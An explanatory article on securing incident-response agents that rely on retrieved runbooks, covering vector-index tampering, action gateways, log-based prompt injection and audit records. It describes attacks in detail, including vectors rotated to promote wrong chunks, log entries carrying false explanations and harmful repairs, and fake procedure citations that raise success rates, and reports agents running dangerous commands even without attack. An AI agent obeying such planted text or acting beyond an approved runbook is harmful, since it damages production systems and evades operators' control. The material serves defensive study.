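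### Removing a withdrawn version from the index

Replacing chunks one by one can leave part of an old runbook behind. Suppose version 11 had three chunks and version 14 has two. Software that overwrites the first two chunks leaves the third in the index, and that chunk contains the dead storage path. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends deleting every chunk with the document's identifier before inserting the new ones.

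That order creates a short gap, because some databases need time before newly inserted vectors become searchable. If the replica fails in that gap, the agent finds no runbook. The software can avoid this by inserting the new chunks as inactive, confirming that a test search finds them, and then switching the status of both versions in one operation. It can then delete the old chunks.

*Beyond Similarity Search* measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between updates when one system held the labels and another the vectors. Keeping both in one database removed the delay. For runbooks, a few milliseconds are trivial compared with the wait for a nightly indexing job.

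Deleting a vector often only marks it as deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that ChromaDB, FAISS and Weaviate, three widely used vector search systems, kept deleted vectors in their index files after confirming the deletion. Ordinary queries no longer returned them, so an agent wouldn't receive the withdrawn text. But somebody who could read the files could partly reconstruct the text, which matters if an old runbook contained a password.

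Deleted vectors can also affect later searches. HNSW, a common type of index, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search moves along these links towards the query. If a deleted vector remains in the network, searches may still pass through it. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that a correctly deleted record can change which passages a search returns, and that adding documents can make the distortion worse because new vectors inherit the distorted paths. Rebuilding the index from the approved files clears these remnants, and most runbook collections are small enough to rebuild every night.

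Text can survive outside the index too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that removing a document leaves its influence in cached prompts and summaries. An agent may have saved version 11's storage path in a note about last year's incident. If every note lists the runbook versions the agent had read before writing it, the team can search for notes based on version 11 and withdraw them as well.

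### Rewriting a runbook creates a new document

Some systems rewrite runbooks before indexing them. An, Yang and colleagues (2024) described an early example in *Nissist*, a system built at Microsoft with Peking University. They argued that chunking could break up a sequence of steps, especially when the steps were spread over several guides. So a language model first rewrote each troubleshooting guide under standard headings and then turned it into small records. Each record had a type, an intent, an action, and a "linker" that connected the result of the action to the next step. The search compared the engineer's request with the records' intents.

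For step 4 of the replica runbook, the intent might be "rebuild a lagging replica" and the action "delete the replica and restore it from the backup". The 6-hour condition might end up in the linker of the previous record. If the search found the rebuild record directly, the agent would not see the condition. The model could also drop the condition or reword it as "if lag is severe".

An and colleagues tested Nissist with 20 engineers and five incidents. They report that it cut mitigation time by about 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones, compared with manual work. It resolved 77% of the simple incidents and 53% of the hard ones without human intervention. The paper gives no figures on whether the records preserved the conditions in the guides.

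Nissist filled gaps using past incident discussions, and it could link records from different guides into procedures that no guide contained. This helped engineers whose problems crossed team boundaries, but the agent could also propose a sequence that nobody had reviewed, even if reviewers had approved each guide.

The signature on version 14 does not cover the model's new text. A company should treat the records as a new document, have the database team compare them with the original, and give the approved records their own signed manifest. The manifest should include the hash of version 14, so that the records expire when the team releases version 15. The same applies to translations, summaries, and introductory sentences that a model adds to each chunk.

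In the AWS trial, by contrast, D'Antonio and colleagues report that people wrote all changes themselves and agents searched the reviewed file itself. This takes more human work, but the team doesn't have to check a second version of every runbook.

### When the text is genuine but its vector is not

Knowledge packs often include ready-made vectors to save time on small devices. A signature can cover those vectors, but it doesn't show that they match the text. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) call this the text-vector gap in *Signed but Steerable*.

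Suppose the company has an approved runbook that tells the agent to retire replicas it no longer needs by deleting them. An attacker who controls the build server gives this runbook a vector that closely matches queries about replica lag. Reviewers find nothing wrong because the text is correct. During an incident, the agent may receive the procedure for retiring a replica when it needs the one for repairing a replica.

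To detect this, a verifier can recompute the vector from the text and compare the two. Processors round numbers slightly differently, so the vectors rarely match exactly, and the verifier has to tolerate a small difference that an attacker can exploit.

**The margin law.** Let θ_g be the angle between the query's vector and the correct chunk's vector, and let θ_c be the angle between the query and the nearest wrong chunk. The correct chunk ranks first because θ_g is smaller. The margin is the difference between them:

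m = θ_c − θ_g.

The verifier accepts a vector if the cosine of the angle between it and the recomputed vector is at least t. This allows a deviation of up to arccos(t). The attacker's best move is to rotate the wrong chunk's vector directly towards the query by that amount, which reduces its angle to θ_c − arccos(t). The wrong chunk takes first place if this is smaller than θ_g, or in other words if

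m < arccos(t).

The share of queries exposed to the attack is therefore the share whose margin is below arccos(t). An operator can calculate it from honest vectors and a log of past queries, without running the attack.

For example, even t = 0.99 allows a rotation of 8.1 degrees. If five queries have margins of 3, 5, 7, 12 and 20 degrees, the first three are exposed. An attacker who can also rotate the correct chunk away from the query gets twice the angle, 16.2 degrees, which exposes the fourth query too.

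Feretzakis and Papaspyridis applied the law to thousands of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models. They counted only questions for which the search had originally ranked the correct passage first.

| Tolerance t | Allowed rotation | Exposed with BGE-M3 | Exposed with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
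| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% |

The first row corresponds to the rounding differences measured between two types of processor. Eight-bit arithmetic, which makes embedding faster, causes much larger differences. A tolerance of 25.3 degrees accepted nearly all of MiniLM's legitimate 8-bit vectors but left 98.4% of queries exposed.

These percentages are for an attacker who knows the exact query. At t = 0.99, an attacker who knew only other questions about the same passage could hijack 21.7% of queries with BGE-M3 and 10.2% with MiniLM. Incident queries may be easier to predict than ordinary questions because monitoring tools generate alerts from fixed templates. The law also applies to each query separately, so one altered index wouldn't necessarily hijack all the exposed queries.

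In two of the study's collections, much of the exposure at the smallest tolerances came from identical documents, which can be swapped without harm. But with versions 11 and 14 in the same index, the margin may be so small that an attacker can put version 11 first even under a very strict tolerance. This is another reason to keep old versions out of the index.

An attacker usually wants the agent to read a particular text, which is harder than promoting whichever wrong chunk is nearest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this with 100 questions on a Raspberry Pi. They added a note claiming that the collection did not contain the requested information, and gave it a vector as close to each query as the verifier allowed. At t = 0.999, the note reached the prompt for 2% of questions. With the tolerance for 8-bit vectors, it reached the prompt for 94%, and the share of correct answers fell from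 75% to 39%.

### Checking a compressed index

Large vector databases save space by storing compressed codes instead of full vectors. One method, product quantisation, splits each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the number of the most similar entry in a shared codebook. Decoding these numbers gives only an approximation of the original vector, so an audit that compares it with a freshly computed vector needs a wide tolerance to avoid rejecting unaltered data.

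Feretzakis and Papaspyridis attacked such an index, built in FAISS from 57,638 documents on financial questions. They set the audit's tolerance at 38 degrees because unaltered vectors differed from their originals by up to that angle. For each of 60 target queries, they took an irrelevant document that originally ranked between 11th and 60th and changed its codes to raise its score. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the irrelevant document ranked first for 25% of the targets. With only 60 targets, the true rate could be from 16% to 37%, and a better attack might do more damage.

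Their solution is to compare codes instead of vectors. The verifier computes a vector from the text, compresses it with a trusted copy of the codebook, and checks whether the result matches the stored codes. Small rounding differences usually don't affect the match because nearby values get the same code.

Occasionally a value lies so close to the boundary between two codes that computers running the same calculation can assign it different codes. Requiring an exact match would have rejected up to 9% of legitimate vectors in one setting. The verifier therefore accepts the neighbouring code, but only where its own calculation falls near the boundary. It then replaces the stored codes with its own, so the publisher can't exploit this tolerance. This method detected all 60 altered documents and accepted every legitimate vector in samples from three hardware platforms.

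The method works only if the attacker can't change the codebook or embedding settings, and it protects the index only until somebody alters it again. The threshold for being near a boundary is a measured value that may not suit other hardware. The tests used two embedding models, English text and simple indexes without HNSW's links, which can't be determined from the text alone. A planted "6 minutes" would also pass if its vector were computed correctly, because the codes would match the false text.

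### VectorPin and dishonest signers

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) studied a different use of altered vectors. An insider smuggles documents out of a company by hiding their contents in small changes to vectors, then taking a backup of the vector database. Security tools that scan documents don't inspect the vectors. Two standard anomaly detectors often caught crude changes but did no better than chance against small rotations of the vectors. An attacker who knew how a detector worked could design changes that it missed.

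As a defence, Wanger proposes VectorPin, a signed record attached to each vector. It contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time of signing. A verifier can tell whether someone has altered the vector, substituted the text, used another model or signed with an unknown key. If an attacker with database access changed the vector of the runbook for retiring replicas, VectorPin would detect the change without recomputing anything.

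Wanger acknowledges that VectorPin doesn't detect a publisher who computes a misleading vector and then signs it. Checking stored codes can detect this, because the check derives the correct codes from the text.

| Problem | VectorPin | Checking stored codes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a vector after signing | Detects it | Detects it at the next audit |
| The signer supplies a vector that doesn't match the text | Accepts it | Detects it |
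| The signer supplies a false instruction with a matching vector | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Someone copies a genuine record to another collection | Accepts it unless the signature covers the collection and record | Accepts it |

VectorPin reserves optional fields for the collection and record identifiers, which a company that uses it should fill in. Product quantisation removes the original vector from the index, so a verifier has nothing to compare with the signed hash unless the company stores the original elsewhere.

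### What vendors provide

In a survey published in May 2026, Wanger found that none of seven vector databases and search tools had a built-in check that stored vectors were unaltered, and none provided signed provenance for them. The survey covered only the products' own features, not software that customers might add.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) found a similar gap in four hosted AI services: AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI. All four could provide sources or citations with their answers, but none offered cryptographic provenance for the collections they searched. A model writes the citations, and nothing ties them to an unaltered source.

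Ansari worked from vendor documentation saved on 22 May 2026, so the finding doesn't cover features added since then. A company should ask its vendor whether the service returns a document's version and hash with each chunk, filters by approval before ranking, and lets customers verify the stored vectors.

A company doesn't need all of this from its vendor if it uses the hosted search only to find the right runbook. The service can return an identifier, and the company's own loader can fetch and verify the file. A fault in the vendor's index could still lead the agent to the wrong approved runbook, or to none.

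### When to recompute the vectors in-house

A company that receives text and vectors from a publisher can discard the vectors and compute its own. The publisher's vectors then don't influence the search, and the company needs neither a tolerance nor a trusted codebook from the publisher.

Rebuilding the index takes little time for most runbook collections. Suppose a company has 200 runbooks with ten chunks each. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that a MacBook Air's CPU computed MiniLM vectors for 57,638 documents in 277 seconds. At that speed, 2,000 chunks would take about ten seconds. The larger BGE-M3 model took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents, so it would need about six and a half minutes for the same chunks. Chunk length would change these estimates, but a nightly rebuild would be practical with either model.

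Recomputing the vectors replaces any that were altered, but it doesn't alert anyone to the change. The company should compare the supplied vectors with its own before discarding them, and investigate large differences. A rough tolerance is good enough here because it affects only whether to raise an alarm, and the search uses the company's own vectors.

Checking stored codes is more useful when a company must keep an index that others can write to, such as a large shared database with copies at several sites. Each site can verify incoming codes before agents search its copy. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight chunks per second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%, which would delay an agent during an incident, so a small device may have to check codes while it is idle.

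## Checking the agent's action against the approved runbook

After verifying version 14 of the replica runbook, the loader can add a line to the prompt stating that two approvers signed it. The model treats that line like any other text, so it may still misread the replica's lag, write a different command from the one in step 4, or follow advice in a log message later in the prompt.

Agents make mistakes even with good instructions. *StepFly*, the Microsoft study of troubleshooting guides, gave two general-purpose agents a set of guides that experienced engineers had corrected. With GPT-4.1, one agent followed the right steps to the right conclusion in 71% of runs, and the other in 80%. When they failed, the first often stopped halfway or wrote faulty queries, and the second mainly ran the wrong steps. Models sometimes rewrote a query they should have copied, leaving out one of its conditions.

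Labels in the prompt influence models. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, sorted log entries into harmless and malicious. The model called 68% of malicious entries harmless when the attacker falsely labelled them as coming from a security administrator. Marking each field and telling the model that field contents were untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Labelling a runbook as signed would probably also make a model more likely to follow it, but an attacker can write the same label in a log entry.

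Companies often write rules for their agents without any software to enforce them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software around the model.

### How an action gateway enforces a runbook

An action gateway can enforce a runbook because its rules are outside the model. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists what such a system needs. It must decide without a model, and always make the same decision for the same request under the same rules. It must deny requests when its rules are unavailable, and sign a log entry for every decision. No action may run unless the system allows it.

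Suppose the agent wants to rebuild replica 3. It submits the runbook's identifier and version, the step number, the replica's name, and its evidence, which is a lag reading from 02:50. The gateway then does the following:

1. **Verify the approval.** The gateway looks up the runbook in its own store of signed manifests. It refuses the request if the version has expired or is no longer current. From here on it uses its own copy of the runbook and ignores the text in the agent's prompt.
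2. **Compare the action with the step.** Step 4 permits a rebuild of one replica from one backup path. The gateway takes the path from the runbook, so the agent can choose only the replica. It refuses a request that names the primary or adds an option that the step doesn't mention.
3. **Test the conditions.** The gateway reads the current lag from the monitoring system and tries to open the backup. If its own reading differs greatly from the agent's, the agent has probably misread something, so the gateway refuses and reports both values.
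4. **Apply the risk rating.** Step 4 is critical, so it needs two approvers. A live risk assessment like Google's can add requirements but not remove any.
5. **Decide.** The gateway permits the action, asks a person, or refuses with a reason such as "lag is 40 minutes; step 4 requires more than 6 hours".
6. **Check again and run the command.** Approval may take ten minutes, and the replica may recover in that time. The gateway therefore repeats the live tests just before it runs the command with its own credentials.

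The agent must have no other way to change production. If it also has a command line and an account that can delete replicas, it can bypass all six steps. Controlling which tools the agent has is not enough either. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit which found that three agent frameworks all restricted the available tools but did not, by default, check the values an agent passed to them.

Researchers have tested similar gates mostly in simulated customer service. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read an airline's database before each change and check, for example, whether a customer's booking qualifies for cancellation. They prevented a meaningful share of the cases where an agent left wrong data behind without triggering an error. The gate in *LedgerAgent* (2026) instead checks a record of what the agent has observed so far. For the replica runbook, live readings are safer,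 because an observation from 20 minutes ago may no longer be true.

These checks take very little time. In *NOMOS* (2026), a model turns a written policy into rules once per policy version, and a gate made of ordinary software then applies them in about 3 microseconds per decision. Having a second model judge each change took 347 model calls over 250 simulations, with no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed. A gate can block forbidden actions, but the agent may still fail its task. Even with the gate, the agent succeeded in only 47.6% of single attempts and completed 32% of tasks in all five attempts.

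*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the same distinction in a theorem. If the gate works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that the gate denies. The theorem doesn't cover the agent's choice among the permitted actions.

### Version 14, version 11 and the planted edit

The table shows how the gateway would handle the invented company's runbook. All the requests come from an agent that can reach production only through the gateway.

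| What the agent read | Actual lag | Request | Gateway's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 14 | 40 minutes | Step 2, restart replication | Permit, and notify the on-call engineer |
| Version 14, but it misread the lag as 7 hours | 40 minutes | Step 4, rebuild | Refuse, because the lag is too short |
| Version 14 | 7 hours | Step 4, rebuild | Ask two approvers |
| Version 11 | 7 hours | Step 4, rebuild | Refuse, because version 14 replaced it |
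| A copy of version 14 altered to read "6 minutes" | 40 minutes | Step 4, rebuild | Refuse, because the approved text requires more than 6 hours |
| A signed version that reads "6 minutes", which two reviewers approved by mistake | 40 minutes | Step 4, rebuild | Ask two approvers |

An agent might read version 11 but label its request "version 14". The gateway would then use the backup path from version 14, so the path in version 11 that no longer works would do no harm.

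In the last row, the gateway misses the planted edit because the signature is valid and the lag does exceed 6 minutes. The two approvers get another chance to notice it, especially if their screen shows how often the condition has been true. Step 2 has a lower rating, so if reviewers had approved a harmful change to it, the agent could run the altered step without asking anyone.

The gateway can also permit a step from the wrong runbook. For example, an agent might apply the procedure for retiring unused replicas to a lagging replica. If the procedure requires only a recent backup and one exists, the gateway permits the request. The conditions should therefore also check that the procedure fits the situation, here by requiring that no application still uses the replica.

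Some stale instructions also pass every test. For example, if a new database release made a manual restart harmful, version 14 would still be the current version and the restart command would still work.

An agent that dismisses a real alarm sends no request for the gateway to check. A timer outside the agent can call an engineer when an alarm stays active too long.

### Prose runbooks, typed steps and fixed tools

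The gateway can compare an action with a step only if software can read the step. An engineer understands "move the applications to a healthy replica", but ordinary software can't reliably determine which commands fit that sentence. A model could make the comparison, but text in its prompt might influence the decision.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between the runbook, which specifies the action, and governance, which limits its target, parameters, permissions and preconditions. A typed step puts both in named fields with fixed kinds of values. Step 4 might look like this:

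- Action: rebuild replica
- Target: one replica of the orders database, never the primary
- Condition: lag above 360 minutes, according to the monitoring system
- Backup path: fixed in the runbook
- If the condition is false: stop and call an engineer

A model can draft these fields from a prose runbook. In *StepFly*, models turned 15 guides into graphs of the steps, their possible next steps, and the conditions for moving on. The models identified over 99% of the steps but got only about 92% of the conditions right. Most of the errors were oversimplified conditions. *StepFly* describes these errors as mostly harmless because its agent also reads the original guide. A gateway, however, would enforce the wrong condition. At that rate, if errors are independent, a model would get every condition right in a four-condition runbook only about 71% of the time. The database team must therefore review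 and sign the typed version too.

The graphs made agents follow the guides more reliably. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent both took the right steps and reached the right conclusion.

| Agent | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which plans as it goes | 71.3% | 66.9% |
| TaskWeaver, which has a separate planner | 80.0% | 72.5% |
| StepFly with step graphs | 91.9% | 81.9% |
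| StepFly with step graphs and prepared queries | 94.4% | 92.5% |

Fixed tools, such as prepared queries, are programs that let the agent supply only a few values. In one guide, prepared queries saved the agent from writing nine queries of up to 27 lines each. It typically filled in five to ten values per query instead.

StepFly's prototype runs hundreds of times a week for more than 70 Microsoft teams, and the researchers report that it cut the median time to mitigate incidents by about 34%. The prototype mainly reads logs and measurements, and engineers review its conclusions before they repair anything. The results therefore show that typed steps help with diagnosis, but they don't show how safely an agent would delete a replica.

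A fixed tool for the rebuild would accept a replica's name and do everything else itself, including checking the lag. Engineers can test such a tool like any other program. But if a fault has damaged the usual backup, the agent can't restore from another one unless the tool has an option for it.

| Form of the runbook | What software can check | What the agent can do when no runbook fits |
|---|---|---|
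| Prose, with a general command line | Permissions and a list of forbidden commands | Improvise, well or badly |
| Typed steps | The action, target, values and conditions | Investigate, and propose a new action to a person |
| Fixed tools | Every case that the tool's authors anticipated | Investigate, and call an engineer |

Suppose a faulty disk is slowing the replica, and the company has no runbook for moving a replica to another machine. An agent with a general command line might complete the move or damage the replica. With typed steps, the gateway would refuse the move, so the replica would stay slow until an engineer responded. If the agent can still read logs and measurements freely, it can shorten that wait by presenting the failing disk's error counts along with the proposed move. If the repair works, the team can turn it into a draft runbook.

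A company can use different forms for different kinds of action. Prose is good enough for most diagnosis, since reading a measurement does little harm. Restarts and failovers can be typed steps, and deletions can have fixed tools.

Typed conditions take work to write. *LedgerAgent* needed 28 hand-written rules for three kinds of customer service and had none for a fourth. Attaching limits to tools reduces this work, because several runbooks can use the same tool. If 200 runbooks share 15 tools that change production, the team writes 15 sets of basic limits and then adds the few conditions specific to each runbook.

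### Logs and alerts that outsiders can influence

Signing a runbook doesn't protect the rest of the agent's prompt. An incident agent also reads telemetry, which consists of logs, alerts, measurements and traces (records of how a request moves through a system). Telemetry often includes text from outside the company. For example, if a visitor requests a page that doesn't exist, the web server may log the address exactly as the visitor typed it.

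Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested whether an attacker without an account could mislead an agent through text in the logs. Their tool, AIOpsDoom, sends requests likely to cause errors and be logged. The requests contain a plausible but false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair, such as returning to a software version with a known security flaw.

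The researchers ran every combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times, for a total of 180 trials. The agent recommended or carried out the attacker's repair in 90% of trials overall, 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1. However, the paper's breakdown lists 20 failed attacks, which would put the overall rate closer to 89%. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked.

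Ordinary prompt injections, which openly tell the model to abandon its task, failed in every run. The agent recognised just over half of them as malicious. AIOpsDoom succeeded because its text looked like useful advice for the agent's existing task.

In one example, the agent added the server's real software version to the attacker's false explanation. An approver who checked that detail would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest. The approval screen should therefore label each claim with its source, such as "text sent by an unknown visitor".

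Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text from telemetry. Before deployment, it sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find, then searches the telemetry for that marker to learn which fields an outsider can fill. A model drafts patterns that recognise those fields, and engineers should check the patterns.

During an incident, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of these fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 300 errors. Engineers can read the original logs.

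No attack succeeded when the researchers repeated their tests with AIOpsShield, which needed between 12 and 132 patterns per application. They also report that agents solved incidents about as well as before. The defence can miss an input that nobody discovered during setup, or free-form text that doesn't fit a pattern. A new software release may add such an input, so the company should repeat the setup with each release. AIOpsShield doesn't cover poisoned runbooks or malicious tools, which reach the agent by other routes.

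*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026, some of them much newer than GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). It placed 32 harmful instructions in realistic cloud logs and error reports, and tested each one five times per model. The agents' task was to investigate and fix problems. Software intercepted their commands, so nothing was damaged.

| Model | Tried to run the planted command exactly | Tried to run any dangerous command |
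|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The two Claude models, which Anthropic released in early 2026, resisted the attacks best. Their results don't apply to every attack, because the tests used only handwritten instructions that weren't adapted to each model.

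Fake runbook references made the planted instructions more convincing. GPT-4o rejected one obvious attack in all five trials but followed another in all five when the text cited a numbered company procedure. Devstral justified running a planted command on the grounds that the logs documented the solution. A gateway would look up the cited procedure number, find no approved runbook and block the action.

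Agents also ran dangerous commands when nobody had attacked them. Given harmless logs, Llama did so in 44% of trials. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, slightly more often than it did under attack. Some of those logs described repairs that engineers had already completed. An incident agent could make the same mistake with last year's report of a replica rebuild.

Telling the models to investigate without making repairs reduced how often they tried to run the planted commands to 2% of trials or less for seven of the eight, but Llama still tried in 30%. Commercial filters caught at most one of the 32 instructions in the logs, although they detected the same instructions outside the logs. Shah recommends checking commands outside the model, limiting permissions, and requiring a person to approve changes.

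A gateway would refuse a software downgrade that no runbook contains, but it can't always prevent an attacker from triggering an approved step. If outsiders send enough traffic to slow a replica, the lag is real and the gateway's own reading confirms it, so they can cause restarts whenever they like. AIOpsShield leaves measurements in place because the agent needs them. Limiting restarts per hour would reduce the damage, and a sudden rise in traffic could be a reason to ask an engineer before restarting.

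False text can also affect what people learn about an incident. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, imitating the end of a log and adding a false verdict corrupted 96% of summaries. When the model had to use fixed templates, it still corrupted 38%. An engineer who reads only a corrupted summary may decide no action is needed.

### Agent-Lock and Decision Cards

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, a prototype gateway for security teams, whose agents might block an address or disconnect a computer during an attack. The agent submits a typed action that lists its preconditions and the source of evidence for each. Software then allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. It always blocks disruptive actions against the most critical machines, and treats any machine missing from the company's inventory as critical.

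The test used 50 synthetic incidents, each run five times, with GPT-4 as the agent's model. Twenty were real threats, 15 were unusual but safe events, ten contained planted instructions, and five falsely implicated the company's own machines.

| Result | No gateway | Checks only the request's format | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair of a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Harmful or wrong action after a safe event | 14% | 10% | 0% |
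| Harmful or wrong action after planted instructions or false evidence | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Checking the format did little because a harmful request can have valid fields. Agent-Lock also gives each source of evidence a trust score, which is low for text from a visitor. None of the ten planted instructions succeeded with that check, and eight succeeded without it. Eight in ten is far more than the 22% rate without any gateway would suggest, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

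The last two rows each cover only 15 incidents, so their zeros are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 20%. Addington measured only the checks on individual actions. The design also has rules for sequences of actions, such as keeping the monitoring system reachable, but these remain untested.

The trust scores can change over time. After each incident, the software updates a source's score τ to

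(1 − η)τ + η if its evidence was good, or (1 − η)τ if it was bad,

where η sets the speed of learning. This helps when a reliable source breaks, but an attacker can use it to gain trust. With η at 0.1, a source that starts at 0.5 needs 16 good results in a row to exceed 0.9. A company should put a fixed upper limit on the score of any field that outsiders can fill.

Decision Cards help an investigator find out why an agent acted. In *From Playbooks to Decisions*, Addington (2026) has one component find evidence and propose an action, a second approve it under a named rule, and a third carry it out. Each card contains the rule, the signed approval, a signed receipt for the action, a hash of the evidence and the hash of the previous card.

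Two analysts used the cards in 50 simulated scenarios. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to find the evidence and rule behind an action, compared with 8.6 seconds in unstructured logs. Addington reports that the cards were also faster than structured logs without signatures, but gives no time for those logs. The improvement may come mostly from clear fields, since a signature doesn't make a record quicker to read.

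The system also stopped every forbidden action in 100 attempts to mislead the component that makes proposals, but the test didn't include an attack on the component that approves them. The equivalent for the replica runbook would be testing the gateway against a deceived agent but not against a stolen approver's key.

The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends that tests for incident agents include outdated runbooks and incorrect tickets. Neither of these prototypes had to handle an approved procedure that had become wrong.

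### The audit record

Decision Cards record the reasons for an action but not everything the agent read beforehand. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record each time text enters the prompt, the agent saves or summarises something, or an action changes production. For a rebuild under version 14, the combined records might include the following:

| Item | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
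| Text in the prompt | Version 14, 40 log entries and one saved note, each with its source and hash | What could have influenced the agent |
| Request | Step 4 on replica 3, citing the lag reading from 02:50 | What the agent proposed, and why |
| Gateway's checks | Lag 7 hours 10 minutes; backup opened; version of the gateway's rules | Why the gateway accepted the request |
| Approval | Two named engineers; one command; used once | Who approved it, and whether anyone reused the approval |
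| Execution | Exact command, start time, end time and result | What happened to the replica |
| Later text | A saved note and a draft runbook | Where the agent's conclusions went next |

The gateway and the software around the model should write these records, because the model's account of what it read may be wrong. The records should be kept in a store that the agent can't change. If the agent's software crashes and restarts from an earlier state, the approval may look unused in the conversation even though the rebuild has already started. A separate count of the approval's uses prevents a second rebuild.

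A hash chain makes changes to the records detectable. The hash of record number i is

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

so altering an old record changes every later hash. Someone could still delete the newest records without breaking the chain. To detect that, the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another system.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a fault such as a reused approval. A log of tool calls revealed 17% of the faults. A standard format for tracing AI systems revealed 23%, but raised false alarms in 35% of the normal runs. The full records revealed 98% with no false alarms, and identified the step that caused the fault in 98% of the faulty runs. Without the links between pieces of text, the records identified the right step in only 48%.

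The researchers chose the kinds of faults and designed the records to reveal them, so real incidents would probably be harder to trace. The records add little overhead, since a record averages 524 bytes and most take less than 25 microseconds to write. The original prompts and logs need much more space, and the company has to restrict access to them because they may contain customers' data.

### Tracing actions after withdrawing a runbook

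Suppose the database team withdraws version 14 on 20 September because it finds restarting replication can interrupt a recovery. By then, that version has been in use for 20 days. At 300 lag incidents a year, agents have probably used it about 16 times, for 16 restarts and one or two failovers.

The team first blocks new requests under version 14 and stops any waiting for approval. It then finds every action that cited this version by searching the gateway's records for the hash of the withdrawn manifest.

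Next, the team searches for every prompt that contained the text, including prompts from investigations in which the agent acted under another runbook or took no action. For example, an agent might have read the restart instructions in version 14 and then applied them to a payments database under the payments team's runbook.

The agent may also have copied the faulty advice into notes, summaries or draft runbooks. The team has to find those documents, then every prompt that contained them, and repeat the search until it finds nothing new. Shah and Kathrotia's records help with this search by linking each saved text to its sources and listing revoked entries. Shah and Kathrotia point out that a company must keep the original session for as long as any saved note depends on it. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days but keeps agents' notes for a year, it can't trace the older notes.

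This search will return too many results, because an agent can read a runbook without relying on it. The team can start with the actions that are hardest to undo and compare each command with the faulty step. It should also check the current state of every affected replica, since a restart that looked successful may have left some data missing.

The gateway doesn't record commands that engineers type themselves after reading an agent's advice. The outdated wiki page at Amazon led to an outage through commands of this kind. To find these commands, the team needs a record of the agent's advice and the command history of the engineers who received it.
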